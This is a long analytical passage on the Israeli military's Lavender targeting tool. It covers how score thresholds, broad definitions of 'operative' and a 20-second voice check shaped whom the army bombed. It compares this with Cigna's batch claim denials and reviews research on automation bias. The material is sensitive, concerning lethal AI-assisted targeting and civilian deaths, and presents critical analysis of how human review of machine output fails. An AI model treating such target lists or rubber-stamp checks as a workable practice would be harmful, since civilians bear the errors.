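Human Rights Watch believes that the tool "Col. Yoav" presented in his 2023 lecture was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology. Like Rehak, it identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. It objects that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so much of the data is unconfirmed. That is a little harsh, since staff can check the results by hand, as the army reportedly did.

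The commander of Unit 8200, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel, wrote in his book that a target machine could use "hundreds and thousands" of features. He listed phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information among the sources. People choose the first features, and the software later finds more. Most features mean little alone, because many people change phones or belong to a large chat group. According to Abraham, a person who has several incriminating features at once gets a high rating.

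War can change what a feature indicates. Frequent changes of address are one of the book's warning signs, and on 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of AI systems in six countries, points out that changing phones and addresses is common in wartime. If Lavender used this feature and nobody corrected for the evacuation, displaced civilians' scores would have risen, and more of them would have passed the threshold even if it stayed the same. Unit 8200 was adjusting the tool in those weeks, so staff may have corrected for it.

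The scores rank people, but someone has to choose how far down the ranking an army should go. According to an article on Israel's military AI published by IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, the threshold for positively identifying a target affects how discriminating a whole campaign is.

### Lower thresholds on days without targets

B., the senior officer, said that the army moved the threshold according to how many targets it had left. On a day when nobody's rating was high enough to authorise a strike, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He attributed this to constant pressure from superiors for more targets. He did not say what the thresholds were, how often they changed or who approved the changes.

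Suppose the usual threshold is 80 and a man has a score of 75, so he is not on the list. The army then runs out of people above 80 and lowers the threshold to 70. He becomes a candidate for a strike on his home, although nobody has learned anything new about him. If the army chose 80 because it thought it needed that much certainty before bombing a house, a shortage of other targets is no reason to accept less.

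B. described lowering the threshold when the names ran out. A commander might defend this by arguing that the certainty an army needs depends on what is at stake, and that during a ground offensive it is worth accepting more mistakes to kill more fighters. That argument is coherent, but it would justify lowering the threshold when the danger to soldiers increased, which is not the circumstance B. described.

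Only B. described this practice, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the list existed. Another officer gave a similar account of the tracking software that alerted the army when a person came home. He said that one day, "totally of my own accord", he added about 1,200 people to the tracking list because the number of attacks had fallen, and that decisions like his were not made at high levels. The tracking list is separate from the score threshold, but in both accounts a lull in the bombing led the army to pursue more people.

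### Why the earlier accuracy test stopped applying

The hand check found that about 90 percent of the names sampled from the list at the time were correct. Lowering the threshold adds names that this check could not have covered. The error rate among the added names, called the marginal error rate, can be much higher than the error rate for the whole list.

An invented example shows the difference. At a high threshold, a tool nominates 20,000 people and 5 percent of the names are wrong, which is 1,000 mistakes. Staff lower the threshold until the list has 37,000 names, and 10 percent are now wrong, which is 3,700 mistakes. The lower threshold therefore added 17,000 names and 2,700 mistakes. In general,

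marginal error rate = (mistakes after − mistakes before) ÷ (names after − names before)

which here gives 2,700 ÷ 17,000, or about 16 percent. The list has not quite doubled, but the number of mistakes has nearly quadrupled.

Even the 16 percent is an average over a wide range of scores. The table splits the added names into two groups, again with invented figures.

| Names, from the highest scores down | Mistakes among them | Error rate in this group | Error rate for the list so far |
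|---|---|---|---|
| First 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Next 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 percent | 7 percent |
| Last 7,000 | 1,600 | 23 percent | 10 percent |

Nearly one in four of the people added at the last step are not militants. But an officer who knows only the share of non-militants on the whole list sees it rise from 7 to 10 percent, which looks tolerable.

Lowering the threshold usually raises the error rate among the added names, because a tool that works at all puts militants near the top. Gaza had perhaps 30,000 militants and more than two million other people, so each reduction leaves fewer militants to find and reaches further into the civilian population. If the scores did not separate militants from civilians within some range, the names added there would be wrong about as often as those just above them. But then the army would have no good reason to choose a man with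 a score of 85 over one with a score of 75, if both scores fell in that range.

The officers did not say how long the list was when staff tested it. If it had 20,000 names and 10 percent were wrong, it contained 2,000 mistakes. If a quarter of the 17,000 names added later were wrong, the list would have contained 6,250 mistakes at its peak of 37,000 names, or 17 percent. Applying the original 10 percent error rate to the whole list would have given an estimate of 3,700. Staff could have found the difference by checking a few hundred of the new names separately, which would have taken about as much work as checking the original sample.

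A lower threshold also has the benefit of including more militants. In the invented example, the longer list contains 33,300 instead of 19,000. Among the first 20,000 names there are 19 militants for every person listed by mistake, while among the last 7,000 there are between three and four. An army could decide that even the last ratio was acceptable. To make that decision knowingly, it would need the error rate for the people it was about to add, which the overall figure of 90 percent does not show.

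### What counted as a Hamas operative

B. said the number of names depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined the term more broadly, the tool began to flag police officers and civil defence staff, who do rescue work and fight fires. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them because, although they helped the Hamas government, they did not really endanger soldiers.

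His remark does not make clear whether the army had lowered the score threshold, changed the category of people it was looking for, or both. Lowering the threshold means accepting weaker evidence that a man is a militant. Widening the category changes who counts as a militant, and it can lengthen a list without raising its measured error rate. Suppose a list of 37,000 names has 3,700 mistakes, or 10 percent, under a broad definition that counts police officers as operatives, and 2,000 of the names counted as correct belong to police officers. Under a definition limited to the military wing, the same list with the same scores has 5,700 mistakes, or about 15 percent.

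A source who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the definition also affected the software's training. He said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and gave the software data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. He did not regard these employees as militants.

Such labels also affect people other than the workers. Civil defence workers presumably call colleagues at all hours during a bombardment and speak to officials of the Hamas government. If the software learns that this pattern is typical of militants, it will give higher scores to other people who communicate in the same way, such as ambulance crews or municipal engineers. The source himself argued that even someone who thought ministry employees deserved to die should see that training on their communications made the tool more likely to pick out civilians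 elsewhere.

Raising the threshold would not reliably remove these mistakes. A rescue worker who closely resembles the rescue workers in the training data may have one of the highest scores on the list. In the invented example above, mistakes are more common among lower scores, which is a reasonable assumption for chance resemblances but not for errors that come from the labels. The team would have had to remove the civilians from the training data and retrain the software to correct those errors.

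One officer said that Lavender marked some minors because, although operatives were normally over 17, "that was not a condition". If the army knew people's ages, it could have excluded minors with a simple rule, whatever their scores.

The army's published definition is narrower than the one the source described. Under the Intelligence Directorate's procedure, as the IDF summarises it, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or directly participates in hostilities. Working in civil defence does not by itself meet that definition. In the October 2026 rebuttal that Ben Kimon reported, the military said its binding directives "explicitly, comprehensively and clearly" distinguish operatives from uninvolved civilians. The directives may well do so, but whoever assembled the training data had to apply the distinction to thousands of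 people, and the military has not published how they did it.

The claim about the training data comes from one anonymous source. B. said that police and civil defence staff appeared among the nominations, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't independently confirm it, because a lower threshold could have produced the same result. Sania and colleagues conclude that loose definitions of a military target, the 10 percent error margin and Lavender's integration with other military systems together made it easier to use lethal force. They rely heavily on Abraham's reporting and acknowledge that little is public about how the army trained and tested the tool.

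### How many targets the army struck

The number of strikes is better documented than the number of names, because the military announced it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, the IDF said it had hit over 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, the 35th day of the war, or about 430 a day. Long War Journal's *Israel releases data on three months of fighting in Gaza* (2024) gives IDF totals of 22,000 by 10 December and 30,000 by 9 January.

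Israel's 2014 war in Gaza lasted 51 days and was by far the deadliest of its three major operations there to that point. It killed 2,205 Palestinians, including 722 militants, according to MERIP, a Middle East research organisation. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the air force struck more than twice as many targets a day in the first four months of the new war as in 2014. About 29,000 of the new targets were in Gaza, or roughly 240 a day, so the 2014 average must have been below about 120. That suggests at most around 6,000 targets in the whole 2014 war. The army therefore struck at least two and a half times as many in the first 35 days of the new war.

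These comparisons are rough. Breaking Defense noted that the IDF does not define "target", so several bombs may have hit one target, and that the air force's figures leave out artillery.

The totals also do not measure Lavender's effect, because they include many targets that had nothing to do with it, such as structures the Gospel put forward. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations among the things the Gospel evaluates. Media reports cited by Human Rights Watch add the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Both tools could therefore lead to the same house, and the public totals do not separate the two.

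The timing is also evidence that Lavender did not drive the pace of the bombing. The air force announced about 3,600 targets in the first hundred hours, more than 800 a day and about twice the average for the first 35 days. According to the officers, the army had not yet given general permission to adopt Lavender's lists, so the most intense bombing must have relied mainly on other sources of targets. The totals do show how quickly the army was using up targets, which makes B.'s account of days without targets more plausible.

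One official figure is hard to reconcile with a list of 37,000. The IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck*, a tally from April 2024, reports that the Intelligence Directorate's target centre marked just over 3,600 targets as threats during the war, in addition to those marked earlier. The tally does not explain what this number covers. If it covers every person the directorate approved, most of Lavender's nominations never became targets. If it covers only structures, or only one unit's work, it has no bearing on Lavender.

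### Who makes the main decision

The person who sets the threshold decides about everyone between two scores before reviewers, who consider one man at a time, see any names. In the invented example, one change of the threshold added 17,000 candidates, 2,700 of them by mistake. To bring the resulting list of 37,000 back to an error rate of 5 percent, reviewers would have had to catch about 1,950 of its 3,700 mistakes without rejecting a single correct name. A reviewer who sees only a name also can't tell whether it comes from the group in which one name in twenty is wrong or the group in which nearly one in four is.

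The choice of threshold is therefore the main decision about who is at risk, unless the examination that follows is serious. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that since everyone has a score, someone can set a threshold, and everyone above it "becomes a target for military strikes". That goes slightly further than the officers did, since they described two steps between passing the threshold and becoming a target, though neither step tested whether the man was a militant.

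The decision to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, regardless of rank, arguably mattered more than the threshold, because without it the army would have had little use for a list of junior suspects. But the threshold determined which people the army treated as militants, and therefore whom the policy covered. B.'s account suggests that the threshold could change from one day to the next, with much less deliberation than a policy change would normally involve.

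Human analysts also have a threshold, the standard of proof they apply, and their superiors can tell them to relax it. But under the older method, each additional name still took an investigation, so a lower standard produced more names only as fast as staff could work. Superiors also had to pass the new standard on to many analysts, some of whom might have objected. Once scores have been calculated, adding thousands of names takes almost no work, and very few people need to know why the names appeared. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said of the way the army uses these systems that "those are human decisions". Setting the threshold is one of those decisions, although a reviewer may see only a longer list from the machine.

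The military rejects the premise and maintains that being listed was never enough to make someone a target without an analyst's own examination. Its statement says the Gospel makes suggestions that an analyst must explore thoroughly, but its description of Lavender mentions no score, ranking or threshold. Col. Yoav's lecture described a tool with a threshold, but the lecture is not evidence that the army bombed people because they had passed that threshold.

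If analysts did examine each person independently, a lower threshold mainly gave them more files to read. It should also have raised the rejection rate, the share of nominations that reviewers turn down. Suppose analysts catch half of the wrong names and never reject a correct one. In the invented example, they would turn down 2.5 percent of the first 20,000 names and about 8 percent of the 17,000 added later. If the military kept the records, it could compare rejection rates before and after each change of threshold. A flat rate as the threshold fell would suggest that reviewers were not catching the extra mistakes.

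## What a 20-second check could and could not catch

Reviewers can reject only the mistakes that their check can reveal. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only check was whether the person was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the army treated a woman on the list as a software error. B., the senior officer, checked by listening to a voice. He told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each name, did "dozens of them every day" and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

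B. slightly understated his own contribution, because a check of this kind does remove some mistakes. How many it removes depends mainly on what the officer listens for, and much less on how long the check lasts.

### How much time the officers had

Checking all 37,000 names on the list at its peak would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or three weeks of ten-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or ten years of the same shifts without a day off. The table also shows two review times in between. It uses 50 names a day for "dozens" and a staff of 50 officers, a number invented because the real one is not public.

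| Time per name | All 37,000 names | One officer's 50 names | 50 officers on ten-hour shifts, all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 17 minutes | less than half a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 4 hours 10 minutes | 6 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 8 hours 20 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 50 hours | 74 days |

The length of the working day doesn't explain why the check was so short. B. checked 50 names in 17 minutes. He could have spent ten minutes on each, thirty times as long, and still finished them in one shift. The officer who said that war left no time to incriminate every target was right if he meant an investigation of an hour or more, because 50 of those do not fit into a day.

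Other duties may have filled the rest of the day. B. said he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", which suggests that he also worked on other stages, and another officer said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Somebody also had to estimate how many civilians were in each house and respond to alerts that a target had come home, which were useful only while he stayed there. If these duties took nine hours of a ten-hour day, B. had an hour left for his 50 names, or a little over a minute each. He could not have spent five minutes checking each one.

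B. gave a different explanation. He said that officers checked at first that the machine had not "got confused", and stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. The early weeks of the war were also the busiest for the air force, so a heavy workload had evidently not ruled out fuller checks, although officers may have had fewer names from Lavender to review then. B. also said that on days when the army ran short of targets, which presumably left officers more time per name, it responded by lowering the threshold.

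Both explanations may be partly true. B. said the short check "saved a lot of time", which matters most to people with other work waiting. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If other duties were limiting the time for each check, more staff would have lengthened it. If the protocol required officers only to confirm the person's sex, more staff would have changed nothing, because an officer would have finished the check as soon as he heard a man's voice.

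### What a man's voice reveals

B. did not say where the voice came from, but it was presumably from a call on a phone the army had linked to the name. An automatic mechanism matched numbers to people, but the officer who described how often phones changed hands in the war said nobody could rely on it completely. If a woman is speaking on a number listed as a man's, the phone has probably changed hands. The voice check is therefore a rough test of whether the army has linked a phone to the right person.

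The test fails when the phone's new user is also male. According to B., a target would often give his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", and the army would then bomb that person in his house with his family. B. said that these cases accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. But the officers said that no later step detected such mistakes, so it is unclear how B. learned how common each kind was.

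The table lists the errors the officers reported. The last column suggests evidence that might have exposed each one, though the officers did not describe anyone using that evidence for junior suspects.

| Reported error | Would the voice check catch it? | What might |
|---|---|---|
| The target's wife now has his phone | Yes | The voice alone |
| His son, brother or another man has it | No | Signs that the phone changed hands, or an earlier recording of the target's voice |
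| A man shares an operative's name and nickname | No | An identity number, a date of birth or a photograph |
| A policeman or civil defence worker communicates as operatives do | No | His employment, and a rule that his job does not make him a target |
| A militant's relative is in frequent contact with him | Only if the relative is a woman | Evidence of what the relative did himself |
| A man used to belong to Hamas, or helps it without pay | No | Recent evidence of his role, and a clear definition of an operative |
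| The person is a minor | Only if he sounds like a child | A date of birth |

An officer could check some of this evidence as quickly as a recording. If a file contains a date of birth and an identity number, an officer can take a few seconds to compare them with those of the operative who has the same name. Matching voices would have been harder, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and the army probably had no earlier recording of many of them. Finding out whether a man fights alongside his brother or only phones him could take days.

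Even with enough evidence to work out that a man drove a fire engine, an officer would still have needed a rule telling him to reject the name. B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative broadly enough to include police and civil defence workers.

The check can also remove a correct name. If a militant gives his phone to his wife, the officer hears a woman's voice and rejects the nomination. For the army this was a small loss, since it could look for the man's new phone, and the rejection may have kept it from following the old one to the wrong place.

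Officers who repeatedly saw that the machine was right may have come to trust it too much. But even a suspicious officer could not have used the check to distinguish a militant from his brother, because it confirmed only that the target was a man.

### How many mistakes the check leaves

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 names, 100 are wrong, and in 20 of those cases the voice belongs to a woman. If the officers never mishear and reject no correct names, the check removes those 20 and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names. The error rate falls from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. An officer who checks 50 of the original names in a day will, on average, see five mistakes, rejecting one woman and approving four men.

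With the same proportions, checking a list of 37,000 would remove 740 mistakes and leave 2,960. The work would take 206 hours, or 17 minutes for each mistake found. That is very little effort to spare a household from a bomb. It is a reason to keep the voice check, and to doubt that a second quick question would have wasted time.

Nobody has published the real share of women among the wrong names. If 5 of the 100 mistakes were women instead of 20, the error rate after the check would be 9.5 percent, and if 50 were, it would be 5.3 percent. It is also unclear whether the hand-checked sample behind the 90 percent figure included women. If it did, and the checkers counted them as errors, somewhat more than 90 percent of the names that passed the voice check were correct.

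The number of women on the list could also have helped the unit estimate how many men were there by mistake. Each rejected woman was reportedly treated as a single error by the machine, but she was also evidence about the process that had listed her. Her presence suggested that a phone had changed hands, and phones pass to men as well. If phones went to other men twice as often as to women, 20 women in a batch would point to about 40 men whom the check had wrongly let through. A unit that kept a daily count could have seen that estimate rise as people fled their homes and lost or shared their phones, and it could have gone back to fuller checks.

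### What a check adds to the machine's output

Hearing a man's voice is weak evidence that he is a militant, since about half of Gaza's residents are male. The usual way to measure such evidence is in odds:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of correct names that pass ÷ share of wrong names that pass)

In the example, there are nine correct names for every wrong one before the check. All the correct names pass, and so do 80 percent of the wrong ones, so the odds that a name is correct become 9 ÷ 0.8, or about 11 to one. An officer who was 90 percent sure of a name before listening should be about 92 percent sure afterwards. If a different check let through only one wrong name in ten, the odds would rise to 90 to one and the error rate would fall to about 1 percent. If wrong names pass as often as correct ones, the check does not change the odds, however long it takes.

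A check generally helps only when it adds information the software lacked or corrects something it misread. An officer who spends an hour on the same call records the software used may notice the same suspicious contacts and reach the same wrong conclusion. Spending five seconds on a date of birth the software never had could be more useful. An officer who remembers the evacuation order can also correct a misreading, because he will not suspect a man merely for changing address that week.

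Much of the useful evidence takes time to find and understand, but the army could have improved the check considerably without returning to the investigations of earlier wars. Suppose that in 60 of the 80 mistakes left in the example, the target's phone had passed to another man, which would fit B.'s claim about the most common error. If a second question caught two thirds of those cases and rejected no militants by mistake, it would leave 40 mistakes among 940 names, or 4.3 percent, about half the error rate after the voice check alone. A real check would also reject some militants by mistake, and whether the gain was worth the extra minutes would depend on how many militants it rejected.

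The military says that its analysts must independently examine every target. Under this rule, an examination is independent only if it uses evidence that did not already go into the nomination, so having a second person look at the same screen is not enough.

### Batch denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna offers a comparison, with review times taken from company records instead of one man's estimate. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

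Cigna's computer system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the combination is not acceptable under Cigna's list, the system flags the claim for denial, and a doctor employed as a medical director signs the denial. Former employees said that these doctors signed in batches without seeing the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

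Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, about 3,000 per working day. Spending even a minute on each would have taken 50 hours a day. Cigna's doctors therefore had too many claims to examine each one properly, whereas 50 names a day did not by itself prevent B. from doing so.

A batch signature is also a weaker check than B.'s. He asked one question about each name and could reject the name based on the answer. A doctor who submits 50 denials together without opening a file learns nothing that would distinguish a wrong denial from a correct one, so the odds in the formula above don't change.

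ProPublica follows a claim for a $350 vitamin D test through several reviews. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he was deficient. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient could hardly document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had also consulted the records, but had checked them for an earlier deficiency, which was no help in judging whether this test had been needed.

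Cigna adopted the short check to save money. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars, about the price of many of the tests. PxDx made denials cheap because doctors no longer had to open the files. Something similar happened with junior militants in Gaza. Earlier lists were short partly because incriminating each man took work, and partly because the army was reluctant to bomb families to kill a minor target. In both cases, the work required for a proper examination had protected people whose cases the institution did not consider worth the effort, and they lost that protection when the institution stopped doing the examination.

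As with Lavender's threshold, Cigna made a large part of the decision before any reviewer saw a case. In 2014 its officials added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. Doctors who later signed those denials were applying the officials' decision.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July 2023 press release, it described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors (Cigna, 2023). In a longer statement, Cigna says the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94 percent of the claims it reviews automatically, and issues denials on less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. A physician can appeal or resubmit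 a claim with an updated diagnosis code, and most patients whose doctors are in Cigna's network should not receive a bill.

These points make a mistaken denial far less serious than a mistaken air strike. But the 94 percent figure does not show how many denials were correct. If it applied in 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about five million claims, and the dispute is over the doctors' review of those 300,000. The share of claims paid would be 94 percent whether all of those denials were right or half were wrong.

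RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, an article on a medical billing trade site, defends the system by comparing it with payroll software. The writer never assumed that the chief executive reviewed every paycheck, and sees no more need for a doctor to review each mismatch between a test and a diagnosis. The comparison works for a claim with a mistyped code, but less well when the code is accurate but leaves out a medical reason for the test, which a doctor is there to notice. Employees also usually know what they should have been paid and will complain if the amount is wrong.

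ProPublica reported an internal estimate that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, appeals could correct at most one denial in twenty, although resubmitted claims would correct some more. A man on Lavender's list could not appeal, because nobody told him he was on it.

### What courts and regulators have done

Several patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

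The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system and issued the denials. The judge disagreed, finding that the plans' wording rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a medical director merely push the button. The judge also found that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. The ruling concerns insurance contracts and a California statute, and has no authority over how armies choose targets. But it is a rare case of a court considering whether a person who formally approves a machine's output has made the decision, and the judge concluded that, on the facts alleged, the doctors had not.

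Other parts of the order favored Cigna. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials come with a particular letter, which these three had not received, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient can easily mistake another kind of denial for a PxDx denial.

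In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The Israeli military similarly insists that Lavender is a database, but neither claim shows what the human reviewer contributed.

The patients' allegations remain unproven. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs were left, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a whole class of patients. Another class action over PxDx, under way in Connecticut, shares witnesses with this one. If Cigna's documents include the logs behind the 1.2-second average, the courts may learn more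 about how its doctors approved denials than anyone outside the Israeli army knows about how officers approved names.

Regulators reacted quickly to the original report, but with few visible results. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that the chair of a US House committee had asked Cigna for its legal memoranda on PxDx and the number of denials overturned on appeal. The chair pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal Medicare programme, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 percent of those appeals. At least 16 percent of those refusals were therefore wrong by the standard of the appeal, though they were a different type of decision from PxDx denials. Several state insurance departments said they would look more closely, and two bodies that accredit health insurers opened investigations. None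 of them appears to have published a finding on PxDx. A 2026 Maryland Insurance Administration *Consent Order* with Cigna deals with a different practice, downcoding.

California has since passed a law on the use of AI in such reviews, *California SB 1120* (2024), which includes the existing requirement that a licensed physician or other licensed professional make any denial based on medical necessity. A doctor who clicks through 50 claims in ten seconds might satisfy the literal wording of that requirement, although the federal judge did not read the same words that way. The law also provides for audits, and *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, says that health plans must periodically review the outcomes of AI-driven decisions. Such reviews could find wrong denials that a doctor's signature would not reveal, if someone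 opens the patients' files.

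## Why reviewers accept what a machine recommends

B. had almost nothing to examine in his 20 seconds, but people accept wrong advice from software even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine. Their experiments suggest why a reviewer might stop noticing mistakes, but the findings only partly fit the Lavender testimony, because the officers said the army had told them not to look for mistakes.

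### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A person who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for more tests because software reported a tumour. A person who fails to act because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software missed. An officer who approves a civilian as a target because Lavender flagged him makes an error of commission.

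*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes four experiments in which 152 volunteers without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message beside each image, supposedly from detection software, was right 67 percent of the time, and the volunteers knew that it was sometimes wrong. They raised more false alarms when the message wrongly reported a cancer. Overall, they also missed more cancers when the message failed to report them, although one of the four experiments showed the opposite.

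People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when evidence shows the program is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

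### The West Point experiment

The same paper reports an experiment on how future army officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed it for a small course bonus. Their course director had invited 529 by email. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

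Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

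To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9 percent) | 143 (9.0 percent) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4 percent) | 718 (45.1 percent) |
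| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

The switching percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The estimates in the bottom row come from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

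Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. There is reason to doubt this, because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. AI advice came with about 44 percent of all rounds. At that rate, about 520 of the 1,180 easier rounds the 236 cadets played would have included advice, which is close to the 516 in the table. If the analysis did include rounds with agreement, a cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed was counted as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

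Cleaner evidence shows that people sometimes use AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right. But when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, the teams abandoned correct answers more than 10 percent of the time.

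The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better established than their aversion, but its cause is unclear. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the model neither AI background nor trust in AI was significantly related to following wrong advice. The difference could also reflect who enters West Point, how seriously the cadets took the task, or the three years between the surveys.

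The experiment also leaves out much of a targeting officer's situation. The cadets completed a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake and no superior asking for more targets. They could not make errors of omission, because they could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, although it usually makes sense to trust a tested tool more. Israeli officers heard a similar assurance, that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time. An officer who responded as the cadets did would have become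 more willing to accept each name.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the aircraft task in the 2022 survey of 9,000 adults to test how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The estimated chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent at the highest level. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so the curve doesn't show whether people relied on AI too much. The levels of familiarity measured in the survey are also out of date.

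### Rare mistakes on a mostly correct list

People miss rare items more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by varying how often a search target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed the target 7 percent of the time when it was present in half of the trials and 30 percent of the time when it was present in 1 percent of them.

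Reviewers seem to accept a machine's recommendations mainly because people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had found one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be somewhat too high. Inattention also contributes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of searches in which 10 or 50 percent of trials had a target.

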